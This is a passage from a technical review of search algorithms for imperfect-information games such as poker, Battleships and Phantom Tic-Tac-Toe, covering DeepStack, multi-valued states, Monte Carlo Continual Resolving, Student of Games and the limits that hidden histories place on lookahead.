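DeepStack played 33 professional poker players from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them. Each player had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the best three results earned prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed all 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. Altogether, the 33 players played 44,852 hands.

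Luck has a large effect in poker, even over thousands of hands. The researchers therefore used AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of the luck in the cards and in DeepStack's own random choices, without biasing the result. It cut the standard deviation by 85%. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand before this correction. The corrected figure was 486, with a 95% margin of error of 40. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

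Of the eleven players who finished, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin. Martin Sturc, who did best of the eleven, lost an estimated 70 per hand, with a margin of error of 119. DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action and its opponents took 15, although some of them were playing several games at once.

Brown and colleagues later pointed out that these professionals were not specialists in the two-player game, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. Libratus beat its four specialists by 147 per hand, with a margin of error of 77. The two win rates are not comparable because the opponents were different, and neither measures how much a best-responding opponent could win.

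### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues stop the search early in another way, which does not need ranges as an input. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game, while the program follows a blueprint. Each choice gives every history at the limit a fixed value, which is the program's expected payoff when it plays the blueprint against that strategy. The opponent must make the same choice in all histories that it cannot tell apart. Brown and colleagues call this approach *multi-valued states* because each history has a list of values instead of one.

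In rock-paper-scissors with higher stakes, if the one-move search lets player 2 choose rock, paper or scissors, it reproduces the original game and finds the correct 40/40/20 mix. If it lets player 2 choose only rock or paper, player 1's best strategy appears to be paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, for an average gain of 0.4 points. But a real opponent can choose scissors, and player 1 then loses an average of 1.6 points per game, which is worse than always playing rock and losing at most 1.

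The theorem is about an ideal version. Suppose player 1 has followed an equilibrium strategy $\sigma_1^*$ up to the subgame. To find an equilibrium strategy for the part above the depth limit, it is enough to know:

- the value of each of the opponent's information states at the start of the subgame when the opponent best-responds to $\sigma_1^*$, and
- player 1's expected payoff from each history at the depth limit when player 1 continues with $\sigma_1^*$, for every *pure* strategy of the opponent, meaning one that never randomizes.

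The values in the first item limit what the opponent can gain, as in other safe methods. The payoffs in the second item let the opponent respond to any change player 1 makes. Since $\sigma_1^*$ is an equilibrium strategy, player 1 cannot do better than by following it, so it is a solution to the search. Any other solution guarantees player 1 the same worst-case payoff.

The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information states, so a real program can offer the opponent only a few. Even a few can give the opponent many options, because it chooses among them separately at each information state. With ten strategies and 100 information states at the depth limit, the opponent has 10^100 combinations.

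Brown and colleagues generate the strategies in two ways. One is to distort the blueprint, for example by multiplying all its folding probabilities by ten and rescaling. The other is to start with a list containing only the blueprint, solve the depth-limited game, compute an approximate best response to the solution and add that response to the list. They repeat these steps until they have enough strategies.

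One experiment varied the number of strategies at the depth limit in a shortened form of hold'em with two betting rounds. The opponent bet three quarters of the pot, a size the blueprint's abstraction did not include. With only one strategy, the search was more exploitable than simply treating the bet as one of the nearby known sizes. With more strategies it became much less exploitable, and with 16 it came close to the result of including the bet in the abstraction from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

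Their full hold'em program, Modicum, used ten strategies at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second. It needed 700 core hours of preparation and ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They tested it against two earlier champions that played entirely from precomputed strategies, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which had needed about 2 million and 250,000 core hours. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% margins of error:

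| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per history | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

In the second round, Modicum estimated the values by simulating the rest of the hand. A version that used a small neural network instead lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10.

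DeepStack's preparation took more than a million core hours. Brown and colleagues attribute much of the difference from Modicum to what the networks have to learn. DeepStack's networks learn how both players should play for any pair of ranges, with over 2,000 inputs and over 1,000 outputs. Modicum's network learns only how a few strategies fare against one blueprint, with 34 inputs and 4 outputs. Modicum's search also needs these values only once per history, while DeepStack recomputes its values in every iteration. This makes multi-valued states compatible with Monte Carlo CFR, which may change the strategy millions of times.

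The disadvantage is that the program needs a blueprint already close to an equilibrium, while a value function on public belief states needs no blueprint. Each search also takes more computation as the number of available strategies grows.

### What a value function has to know

Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, unify both approaches in one theory. In its most general form, a value function takes a history at the depth limit and both players' strategies in the trunk (the part of the game above that limit), and returns a number.

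One way to get values for a depth-limited game is to fix the trunk strategies and find an equilibrium of the rest of the game. The resulting depth-limited game has the right solutions, but CFR may fail to find them. Kovařík and colleagues initially believed that these values were enough.

Their counterexample starts with a round of Matching Pennies. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, with a tiny bonus for two heads. Player 1 then sees the outcome and can either do nothing, which is clearly better, or give the opponent 1,000 points. But an equilibrium does not constrain what player 1 would do after an outcome that player 1's own strategy rules out, so a value function may include the 1,000-point gift in its value for that outcome.

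CFR begins with both players choosing at random. Because of the bonus, player 1 then switches entirely to heads and player 2 to tails, so player 1 loses a point each time. Choosing tails would win player 1 a point, but because player 1 now never chooses it, the value function returns −999 for that outcome, and player 1 stays with heads forever.

The values must therefore also be correct at information states that a player could reach by changing only their own strategy. Kovařík and colleagues call such value functions *counterfactually optimal*. They prove that depth-limited CFR with such a value function has the same guarantees as CFR-D, so its exploitability in the trunk falls to zero. As with the subgames of CFR-D, CFR produces suitable values without an extra step if it keeps the two players' ranges separate instead of merging them into one probability per history.

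To evaluate a public state at the depth limit, the function needs only both players' ranges there, not the whole trunk strategy or any information about other public states. This is why DeepStack's networks can evaluate one public state at a time.

A search method that works for all games must consider the whole public state. Kovařík and colleagues take any two histories in a public state, assuming that the players' information does not allow a finer division. They show that in some game with the same trunk, removing one history from play changes the equilibrium value of the other. This happens because information states overlap. In Kuhn poker after a check, player 2 with the king cannot tell whether player 1 has the jack or the queen. If player 1 stops checking with the jack, player 2 may play the king differently, which changes player 1's best reply with the queen. That reply also affects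 what happens when player 2 has the jack. The result doesn't rule out searching less than the whole public state in particular games.

In this theory, multi-valued states are value functions that are optimal against a limited set of strategies. Kovařík and colleagues also restate the theorem for an imperfect blueprint. If the opponent can choose among all undominated pure strategies, the strategy found by search, followed by the blueprint beyond the depth limit, is no more exploitable than the blueprint alone. The result is an equilibrium only if the blueprint already plays an equilibrium beyond the depth limit, and finding that part usually requires solving the trunk as well. They see the theory mainly as a guide to designing good heuristics. They conjecture that the errors from an imperfect blueprint and from a short list of strategies may partly cancel, although in the worst case they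 could add up to a very exploitable strategy.

The right values are not always unique, which could cause problems for a neural network. If player 1 chooses heads and tails equally often in Matching Pennies, every reply by player 2 is optimal, and different replies give heads and tails different values. This did not cause problems in the experiments. In three games, depth-limited CFR with a simple network produced strategies of low exploitability if and only if the network was close to optimal.

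### Adding search to a trained policy

Many game-playing programs consist of a *policy network*, which takes a player's observations and directly returns action probabilities. A network trained with Regularized Nash Dynamics reached human-level play in Stratego without search. Such networks can still make elementary mistakes. In one late position in a small game of Battleships, only five shots made sense, but a policy network trained for three days chose one of them less than 45% of the time.

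*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) adds multi-valued states to such a network. Its method, SePoT, trains a second network, the *critic*, on the same games that train the policy. This training requires no search. For each history, the critic estimates the player's expected payoff against several altered versions of the opponent's policy. During a match, the search lets the opponent choose among these versions at the depth limit.

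One of the versions is the unaltered policy, so the critic also supplies the opponent's values for the gadget game. The policy network supplies the player's own range. SePoT can therefore start a safe search at any public state whose histories it can list. DeepStack uses continual re-solving, so it must search at every earlier decision to get the same information. Starting the search late matters in Battleships, where the public state is far too large to search at first but shrinks as the players reveal information.

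Kubíček and colleagues tested SePoT against policies without search in six settings, playing more than 100,000 games in each, and SePoT won more in all six. It searched only subgames with at most 100,000 histories. The gain was 0.84 points per game in Battleships on a 5×5 board and 0.42 on a 7×7 board, but at most 0.04 in Goofspiel, where few subgames were small enough to search. In Leduc hold'em and a small version of Goofspiel, searching either lowered exploitability or left it unchanged.

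The general error bounds for this kind of search apply to SePoT, but some value error would remain even with a perfect critic, because the trained policy only approximates an equilibrium and the altered versions may not include the opponent's best responses.

A program can also use the choice at the depth limit to exploit a weak opponent. Earlier depth-limited methods assumed perfect play beyond the limit, so they could not take advantage of later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) removes this restriction. As in Li and Huang's method, the opponent follows a known model with probability $p$ and plays freely otherwise. At the depth limit, both players choose from a list of strategies, but in the part of the game where the opponent follows the model, the opponent's list contains only the model.

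In Battleships on a 2×2 board with a single one-square ship each, Milec and colleagues tested an opponent who always shoots at the top left corner last. Placing the ship there wins every game. The earlier method earned only the value of the game, 0.25, until its search was three opponent moves deep, but the new one found the winning placement with a search one move deep. In Leduc hold'em, the new method won 4.2 chips per hand instead of 1 from an opponent whose main mistakes came in the second round. Against random opponents, the difference was small, 2.54 to 2.48.

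The method provably finds the best compromise between exploiting the model and guarding against a free opponent if both lists contain every undominated pure strategy and the values and solver are exact. On a 5×5 Battleships board with two small ships, such a list would have about 10^25 entries, whereas the lists in the experiments had two to four. In Leduc hold'em, where player 1's list had only a very passive and a very aggressive strategy, no setting of $p$ produced an unexploitable strategy.

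## Monte Carlo search with guarantees

Depth-limited search needs extensive training or a good blueprint, and a program given the rules shortly before a match has no time for either. Monte Carlo search can start from the rules alone, but Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search has no worst-case guarantee. Two later methods were designed to provide one.

### Online Outcome Sampling

Lisý and colleagues based Online Outcome Sampling on outcome sampling, the form of Monte Carlo CFR that follows a single playthrough per iteration. The offline method reserves memory for every information state before it begins. The online version starts with only the first one in memory and repeats these steps:

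1. Start at the beginning of the game, even if the match is well under way, and play forward. At information states in memory, use the current regret-matching strategy, with some random exploration by the player whose regrets are due for an update.
2. On reaching an information state that is not in memory, add it, then play random moves to the end of the game.
3. Go back along the part of the playthrough that is in memory. Update one player's regrets and the other player's average strategy, dividing each update by the probability of having sampled it.
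4. Do the same with the players' roles swapped.

When time runs out, the program draws its move from the average strategy at its current information state.

Starting samples from the beginning of the game solves the coin game, in which player 2's best strategy depends on a payoff that neither player can receive any more. If player 2's strategy drifts towards an even mix, player 1's regrets lead player 1 to choose left more often. More samples then reach player 2 after a left, and these samples correct player 2's strategy.

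Late in a match, however, few samples from the beginning would reach the current position. The program therefore directs a fixed share of its iterations towards that position. *Information set targeting* samples only playthroughs that pass through the program's current information state. *Public subgame targeting* samples from all playthroughs with the same public actions, whatever the private cards. Information set targeting is more focused, but it uses knowledge that only one player has, which can distort the strategy in a short search.

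Some iterations must remain unsteered, or the search would ignore heads in the coin game, as Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search does. Any fixed chance of sampling heads is enough, because dividing by a small probability gives the rare samples more weight. When Lisý and colleagues steered every iteration in Liar's Dice, the strategy stopped getting closer to equilibrium. But in Goofspiel and a small poker game, steering every iteration gave the least exploitable strategies when time was very short.

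Steering also gives old samples too much weight relative to new ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the million samples drawn before the match reached a certain information state. Each had a probability of 0.001, so its updates were weighted by 1/0.001 = 1,000. When the match reaches that state, steering sends half of the next million samples there. These have a probability of 0.5, so their updates are weighted by only 2. The first 1,000 samples, drawn when the strategy was still crude, would together count as much as the 500,000 later ones. The program corrects this by multiplying the new updates by 0.5/0.001 = 500, so that each sample counts about equally.

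### The convergence claim

Lisý and colleagues prove that for any error ε and failure probability $p$, a long enough search produces an ε-equilibrium with probability at least $1-p$, provided it explores and leaves some iterations unsteered. Every ending then has a positive chance of being sampled, so the tree eventually contains the whole game and the method becomes ordinary Monte Carlo CFR with an unusual sampling scheme.

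Online Outcome Sampling's results against Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search depended on the game and the time available. In six-card Goofspiel with 0.1 seconds per move, it won about half its games from either seat. In 13-card Goofspiel with one second per move, it won 28% of its games as first player against the version with the standard scoring rule. In Liar's Dice with two dice each, it lost to that version with one second per move but beat it with five seconds. In the small poker game, it lost from both seats.

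The theorem applies to a single search. During play, the program runs a new search at each decision and uses the result only at the current information state, so its play is only locally consistent.

Šustr and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their work on soundness with Coordinated Matching Pennies, where player 2 is unexploitable only if the probabilities of heads in $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy $p+q=1$. The program steers its samples toward whichever state the match reaches, then plays the $p$ it finds in $s_1$ or the $q$ it finds in $s_2$. These two values can belong to different equilibria, so they may not sum to 1. Public subgame targeting has the same problem, because both players see whether chance picked $s_1$ or $s_2$.

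Šustr and colleagues imitated the two searches with biased runs of Monte Carlo CFR. They averaged the results over 30,000 random seeds, with a million iterations per run:

| Search | Average $p$ | Average $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards $s_1$ | **0.499** | 0.501 |
| Steered towards $s_2$ | 0.328 | **0.672** |

Each row on its own has an exploitability of about 0.001, but the program plays the two numbers in bold. These add up to 1.171, so player 1 can win 0.17 points per match by always choosing heads.

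In Kuhn poker, player 1's searches were steered towards the jack, the queen or the king. The strategy combined from these searches was more exploitable than the worst single run of any of them.

Šustr and colleagues gave the searches different starting regrets so that they would settle on different equilibria. These regrets were no larger than a normal search could accumulate in 500 samples. Heads and tails are interchangeable in Coordinated Matching Pennies, so without the starting regrets each search's strategy would average out to an even mix over many seeds, and an opponent who could not see the seeds would gain nothing. The experiment refutes the guarantee, but 0.17 is therefore not an estimate of what the unmodified program would lose.

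### Monte Carlo Continual Resolving

Monte Carlo Continual Resolving, which Šustr and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses outcome sampling but keeps its successive searches consistent through safe re-solving. Before the match, it samples from the start of the game to estimate the opponent's counterfactual values wherever the program might first act. During the match, it uses continual re-solving as DeepStack does, but solves each gadget game by sampling playthroughs from the current public state to the end of the game.

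These samples are faster because they skip the part of the game that is already over. The program can also discard information states that the match has passed, whereas Online Outcome Sampling has to keep them, so its memory use grows during the match.

The method also works in games where the order of turns is less regular than in poker. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks, and a player who picks an occupied square tries again. The opponent doesn't learn how many attempts there were. One player may therefore act several times in the same public state, and histories that the opponent cannot tell apart may include both a history and its continuation. The gadget starts only from the earliest histories in the public state to avoid counting the same line of play twice.

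Šustr and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $(1-p)^{N+1}$, the exploitability of player $i$'s strategy is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}+1\right)\frac{|\mathcal I_i|\,\Delta\sqrt{A}}{\delta}\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{T_0}}+\frac{2N-1}{\sqrt{T_R}}\right).$$

The factors are:

- $p$, the chance of failure allowed in each of the $N+1$ searches. For $p=0.01$, the first factor is about 15.
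- $|\mathcal I_i|$, the player's number of information states, $\Delta$, the range of payoffs, and $A$, the largest number of actions, as in the bound for CFR.
- $\delta$, the smallest probability of sampling any ending, which makes the bound very large in long games.
- $T_0$, the number of iterations before the match. This search contributes two errors, one in its strategy and one in the values it passes on.
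- $T_R$, the number of iterations in each of the $N$ re-solves. Each re-solve contributes the same two errors, except that the last has no values to pass on, which leaves $2N-1$.

Exploitability therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$ if both iteration counts grow together. Extra time before the match reduces only the first term in the last bracket.

The bound is very loose. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, with $p=0.01$, a million iterations per search and random exploration 60% of the time, the bound is about 570 chips per hand, although a player can lose at most two. It is loose partly because it treats every subgame as equally large, while subgames shrink quickly as a match goes on. Šustr and colleagues note that a more careful proof would replace $N$ with a small constant.

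### Estimating the opponent's values

The proof assumes that each search also returns the exact counterfactual values of its average strategy. Computing these would require traversing the whole remaining game, which sampling is meant to avoid, so the program estimates them from its samples. A plain average over iterations works badly. In a rock-paper-scissors variant with one payoff of 100, its error eventually started to grow. Weighting each iteration by its strategy's probability of reaching the history made the estimates converge to the right values.

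No such weighting works in every game, because the value of an average strategy need not be a weighted average of the individual strategies' values. Šustr and colleagues construct two sequences of strategies that are identical up to a certain history and have the same value there in every iteration. Any weighted average of these values gives both sequences the same estimate, but their average strategies are worth 0.58 and 0.77 because the sequences divide the later choices differently. An unbiased estimate exists, but it is too noisy to use. The estimation error would add another term to the bound, which the theorem does not limit.

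Estimates stabilized quickly in the small versions of Liar's Dice and poker, long before the strategy was good. In 13-card Goofspiel and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, they were still changing after 100,000 samples, a typical budget for one search.

### Results, and what a lost match shows

Šustr and colleagues used four kinds of games, with these numbers of histories:

| Game | Small version | Large version |
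|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 41,331 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Liar's Dice | 147,456 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Simplified poker | 23,760 | 8 × 10^8 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | – | 10^10 |

Programs had 0.3 seconds before each match and 0.1 seconds per move in the small games, and 5 seconds before each match and 1 second per move in the large ones. Each pair played thousands of matches.

Exploitability could be measured only in the small games. It fell as time per move increased for every method tested. It fell faster than with Online Outcome Sampling when the value estimates were good, and more slowly when they were poor. Keeping regrets from one search to the next made the program less exploitable at first but slowed its improvement. This variant has no supporting proof.

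During matches, the program also steered 90% of its samples towards its current information state. This made the search depend on private information, so it could again play different hands according to different equilibria. The exploitability tests did not include this steering.

Against a random player in large Liar's Dice, the version of Monte Carlo Continual Resolving that starts each search afresh won 82% of the maximum payoff, compared with 46% for Monte Carlo CFR without re-solving. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where the public tree does not branch and re-solving saves little, Monte Carlo Continual Resolving won 22% to 26%, while two versions of Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search won more than 50%. Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search also won the direct matches in every game except small Liar's Dice.

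These losses don't show that Monte Carlo Continual Resolving is the more exploitable of the two. Suppose one player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and another always chooses rock. The rock player wins 0.1 points per game on average. No strategy can win more than that from the mixed player, but always playing paper wins a full point per game from the rock player. A near-equilibrium program can lose to a very exploitable one because it doesn't look for the other's weakness.

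The losses are evidence of exploitability, since a program that loses by more than the value of the game must be exploitable by at least the difference. Nobody has measured how exploitable either program is in the large games. In Leduc hold'em, a small game, Schmid and colleagues computed the exploitability of Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search with 84 combinations of settings. The best combination had an exploitability of 0.465 chips per hand, while a policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, without search, reached 0.078.

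### Growing-tree CFR

Student of Games, the program of Schmid and colleagues, uses sampling for a different purpose. Its values come from a neural network, as in DeepStack, and its simulations only decide where to extend the search tree. DeepStack's designers fixed the shape of its lookahead using their knowledge of poker. *Growing-tree CFR* starts with the current public state and its immediate successors, then alternates between two phases:

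1. **Regret updates.** Run CFR+ on the whole tree, calling the network for counterfactual values wherever the tree stops.
2. **Expansion.** Sample a history from the current beliefs and play forward until the simulation leaves the tree, then add new public states at that point. Half of the weight in choosing actions goes to CFR's average strategy. The other half goes to a rule from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, which favours actions that have high values or that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried.

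In games with hidden information, each expansion adds every successor, rather than only the most promising one as in chess and Go, because an equilibrium may mix several actions where those games need only a single good move. Every regret update covers the whole tree, which grows with each expansion, so the running time grows with the square of the number of iterations.

The network learns from self-play, whereas DeepStack's learned from randomly generated situations. Each search records the public belief states where it called the network. A separate process solves some of these with its own growing-tree search, and the network trains on the results.

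During a match, the program re-solves at each decision. If the previous tree does not include the current public state, which can happen outside poker, the program starts the gadget at the last state before it that the tree includes, and grows the new tree only below the current state.

### The soundness theorem

After one initial search and $D$ re-solves, exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

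Here $F$ is the largest number of public states at which a search calls the network, $\varepsilon$ is the network's error, $N$ is the largest number of information states inside the tree, $U$ is the largest difference in counterfactual value between two strategies, $A$ is the largest number of actions, and $T$ is the number of iterations. The program must never remove a public state from the tree during a search. As with DeepStack, the bound grows linearly with the number of decisions, and more iterations cannot remove the network's error.

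The initial search contributes 2, one for each player's regret. Each re-solve adds 5: two for the players' regrets in the new solution, one for the program's regret in the previous solution, and two for the values in the gadget. The gadget uses the opponent's average values from the previous search instead of best-response values. DeepStack did the same without a proof, which this theorem provides.

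The theorem also measures the network's error more sensibly. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies has chosen heads with probability 0.501, and player 2 wins on a mismatch. Player 2's only best response is tails, so heads is worth −1 to player 1 and tails is worth 1. DeepStack's theorem compares the network's output with these exact values, so a network that returns 0 for both has an error of 2. But both values would be 0 if player 2 flipped a coin, which would lower player 2's expected payoff by only 0.002, and the new measure counts this as the error. The new measure also avoids a sudden jump, since the exact values swap when player 1's probability of heads moves from 0.501 to 0.499.

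In each hand, the poker version considers only folding, calling and one bet size, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot, so the theorem does not apply to it in full no-limit hold'em.

### Results in four games

In Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map, both longer training and longer searches reduced exploitability. The full-sized games are too large to measure exploitability in, so Schmid and colleagues relied mainly on matches.

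In no-limit hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3.1 million hands. The paper gives a margin of error of 3, but calls it a 95% interval in one place and one standard error in another. Poker-specific programs had beaten Slumbot by more. ReBeL, which also combines search with self-play, won by 45, and Supremus, an improved DeepStack, won by 176. Local best response attackers that could only fold or call lost 434 per hand to Student of Games and 428 to DeepStack.

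In the game Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive across a map of London but see the fugitive only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, uses determinization. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot with 400 simulations per search, while PimBot used 10 million. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with one million.

In chess and Go, Student of Games was strong but clearly behind AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues compared the programs by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of games. In chess, Student of Games was 172 points below AlphaZero when both used 60,000 simulations, and 38 points above Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess program, running on four threads for one second per move. In Go, it was 1,101 points above the program Pachi but 1,169 below AlphaZero with the same number of simulations.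 It won two of 400 Go games against a weaker setting of AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden.

### The three methods compared

| | Online Outcome Sampling | Monte Carlo Continual Resolving | Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples start at | The beginning of the game | The current public state | The current public state, to grow the tree |
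| Kept between decisions | Regrets and average strategies for every information state added so far | Own range and the opponent's values, plus regrets in one version | Own range and the opponent's values |
| Proved | Each single search converges to an equilibrium; the combined play may not | Exploitability falls as $1/\sqrt T$ with exact values | Exploitability falls as $1/\sqrt T$, down to a level set by the network's error |
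| Needed before the match | Nothing | A search from the beginning, 0.3 to 5 seconds in the tests | Large-scale self-play training |

Monte Carlo Continual Resolving needs almost no preparation, but it must find good values for the opponent in the first few seconds, and all its later play depends on them. Student of Games moves that work into training, which takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's training ran 3,500 parallel processes, each with a specialized AI chip. The Student of Games network also needs both players' ranges, so the program has to list every information state in a public state before it can evaluate that public state. Schmid and colleagues call this a limitation because the list can be prohibitively long in some games.

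## How dependence on full histories limits lookahead

In poker, the list of information states that Student of Games and DeepStack need for each public state is short and never gets longer. In games with hidden moves it can grow with every move, until the list alone uses up the computation the program had for looking ahead. The argument has four premises:

1. Optimal play may depend on everything a player has seen and done, so a strategy needs a separate entry for each information state.
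2. Sound re-solving has to start from every history in the current public state, including those that the player to move can rule out.
3. When moves are hidden, the number of these histories grows exponentially with the length of the match.
4. A *tabular* solver, which stores separate numbers for each information state, has to visit all of these histories and everything that can follow them.

If all four hold, a fixed computing budget buys only a short lookahead, and the lookahead gets shorter as the match goes on.

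The growth in the number of histories follows from a game's rules, but researchers have contested the other three premises. Searches that keep only some of the histories challenge the claims about what re-solving needs and what a solver must visit. Strategies with limited memory challenge the claim that good play needs a separate entry for each full history.

### Counting histories in a small game

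In one example game, four squares form a ring. In each round, both players secretly pick a square. Player 1 then learns whether they picked the same one, and player 2 learns whether player 1's square is the next one clockwise from player 2's own. Neither player learns what the other was told, and the only public information is the number of rounds played. The payoffs don't affect the count.

In each round, a player makes one of four moves and gets one of two answers, which gives eight combinations. A player therefore has $8^t$ information states after $t$ rounds, or 1,073,741,824 after ten. A CFR solver stores a regret and an average-strategy weight for each of the four moves at each information state. At four bytes per number, one player's information states after round ten would take 34 gigabytes.

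There are more histories than information states. Each round has 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of moves, and the moves determine both answers, so there are $16^t$ histories after $t$ rounds. After ten rounds, an information state contains 1,024 histories on average.

If the program can handle at most $10^9$ histories at its depth limit, a search from the start of the game can cover seven rounds, since $16^7$ is about 2.7 × 10^8 and $16^8$ is about 4.3 × 10^9. After four rounds of play, the public state contains $16^4$ = 65,536 histories, and a search from there can cover only three more rounds. After seven rounds, the program can list the current histories but cannot look ahead, and after eight it cannot list them.

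In general, if the public state $S$ contains $|H_S|$ histories and each round multiplies them by $b$, a budget of $B$ histories allows a lookahead of $d$ rounds as long as

$$|H_S|\,b^d\le B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\le\log_b B-\log_b|H_S|.$$

The second logarithm is the amount of lookahead lost to hidden information. In chess, $|H_S|$ is always 1, so the loss is zero. In the ring game, the loss grows by one round for every round played. Faster hardware helps little, because each additional round of lookahead takes 16 times as much computation.

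Public information lowers the price. The table shows how far the same budget reaches if an announcement after each round narrows down the 16 pairs of moves:

| Pairs still possible after the announcement | Lookahead at the start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no announcement) | 7 rounds | 3 rounds | None: the current histories exceed the budget |
| 4 | 7 rounds | 5 rounds | 3 rounds |
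| 1 (both moves revealed) | 7 rounds | 7 rounds | 7 rounds |

The estimated lookahead is longer when we count information states instead of histories. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, describe the computational requirements of CFR as linear in the number of information states. A limit of $10^9$ information states per player would allow a lookahead of nine rounds from the start of the ring game, or five more rounds after four have been played. The lookahead still shrinks by one round with each round played.

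### Why a player may need the whole history

In some games, a player who uses only the latest observation does measurably worse. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies an agent whose observations an adversary can falsify. One test used Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Without an adversary, the agent's expected score was 0.857. When agent and adversary both ignored the past, it fell to about 0.759. Letting both use their full histories raised it to 0.817, recovering more than half of the loss, because the agent could compare observations over time and detect the manipulation.

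The experiment shows that the past can matter, but it does not show that a player needs all of it. In Freeway, a consolidation step left the solver with only 5,242 groups of histories, and it finished in about two seconds even at a depth of 12 steps. Randomly generated games with four actions per step were much harder, with the number of groups quadrupling at each additional step, from 87,375 at depth 8 to 1.4 million at depth 10. The solver computed exact solutions up to depth 10, where it needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Memory was the main obstacle to going deeper.

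A player may need the full history because the rules of a game can make any early observation decisive. In the ring game, the final payoff could depend on whether the players picked the same square in round one, so Player 1 would still need the first answer ten rounds later. A method that has to work for every game therefore can't rely on any particular observation being safe to discard.

### Why histories that reach the same world state cannot be merged

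A chess program that reaches the same position through two move orders evaluates it only once. This saves a lot of work, and it's safe because the value depends only on the position. This shortcut fails when players have private information.

Suppose player 1 hides a coin under one of two cups. Half the time, player 2 sees where the coin is, and player 1 never finds out whether this happened. Player 2 then picks a cup, and player 1 wins a point if the pick is wrong. Two histories lead to the world state "the coin is under the left cup and player 2 is about to pick". This state is worth 0 to player 1 if player 2 saw the coin, and 1/2 if player 2 did not see it and player 1 uses both cups equally often. If a program merges the two histories, player 2 must play the same way in both and loses 1/2 on average instead of 1/4.

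Planners for a single decision-maker avoid this problem by merging histories according to belief, the probability of each world state given what the player has seen. Becker and Sunberg (2025) explain in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* that this does not carry over to games, because a player's belief depends on how the opponents play, which the search is still computing.

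In the ring game, suppose player 1 learns that the two squares were different. Player 2 could be on any of the other three squares, each with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on player 2's strategy. CFR changes that strategy in every iteration, so two histories that lead to the same belief in one iteration may lead to different beliefs in the next.

Even a correct belief about the world state is not enough to determine values in these games because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, values also depend on what each player believes about the other players' beliefs. In the coin game, player 1's prospects depend on how likely player 2 is to know the answer, which can't be inferred from the coin's position.

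Merging two histories is safe if they reach the same world state and every player has the same information state in both. Under perfect recall, each player's contribution to the reach probability is then identical, so the program can add the chance probabilities and treat the two histories as one. In poker, for example, this applies when the same three shared cards arrive in a different order. Merging saves nothing in the ring game, because each player remembers every square they picked, so no two histories give both players the same information states.

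Becker and Sunberg's own method works within this limit. Their tree has a separate node for each joint sequence of actions and observations, and they use samples only to approximate the distribution of world states within each node. The method therefore doesn't depend directly on the number of world states, which may be infinite for a robot moving in continuous space, but the number of nodes still grows exponentially with depth.

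### From one player's cards to the whole public state

A poker player holding two kings can rule out every history in which they hold other cards, but Kubíček and Lisý explain that a sound search must include those histories anyway. Otherwise the simulated opponent plays as if it could see the kings, as happens in Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search.

Šustr and colleagues give a precise rule for which histories must share a public state. Two histories are linked if at least one player cannot tell them apart. The smallest possible public state containing a history also contains every history connected to it by a chain of such links. If no chain connects two histories, it is common knowledge that both players can tell them apart.

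In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 has the queen. Player 1 then considers two deals possible, QJ and QK, where the first letter is player 1's card. In QJ, player 2 has the jack and cannot rule out KJ, and in QK, player 2 has the king and cannot rule out JK. In KJ, player 1 would have the king and could not rule out KQ, and in JK, player 1 would have the jack and could not rule out JQ. These two steps add all four deals that player 1 knows to be impossible.

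Smaller public states are better because they give smaller subgames, but Šustr and colleagues note that the smallest ones can be hard to find. Their definition also allows coarser groupings, up to putting the whole game into one public state. In the ring game, the 16 pairs of squares in each round can't be split into smaller public states, because chains of links connect them all. An answer can reveal the other player's square, but never to both players at once, so every pair is linked to at least two others.

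### Poker and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe

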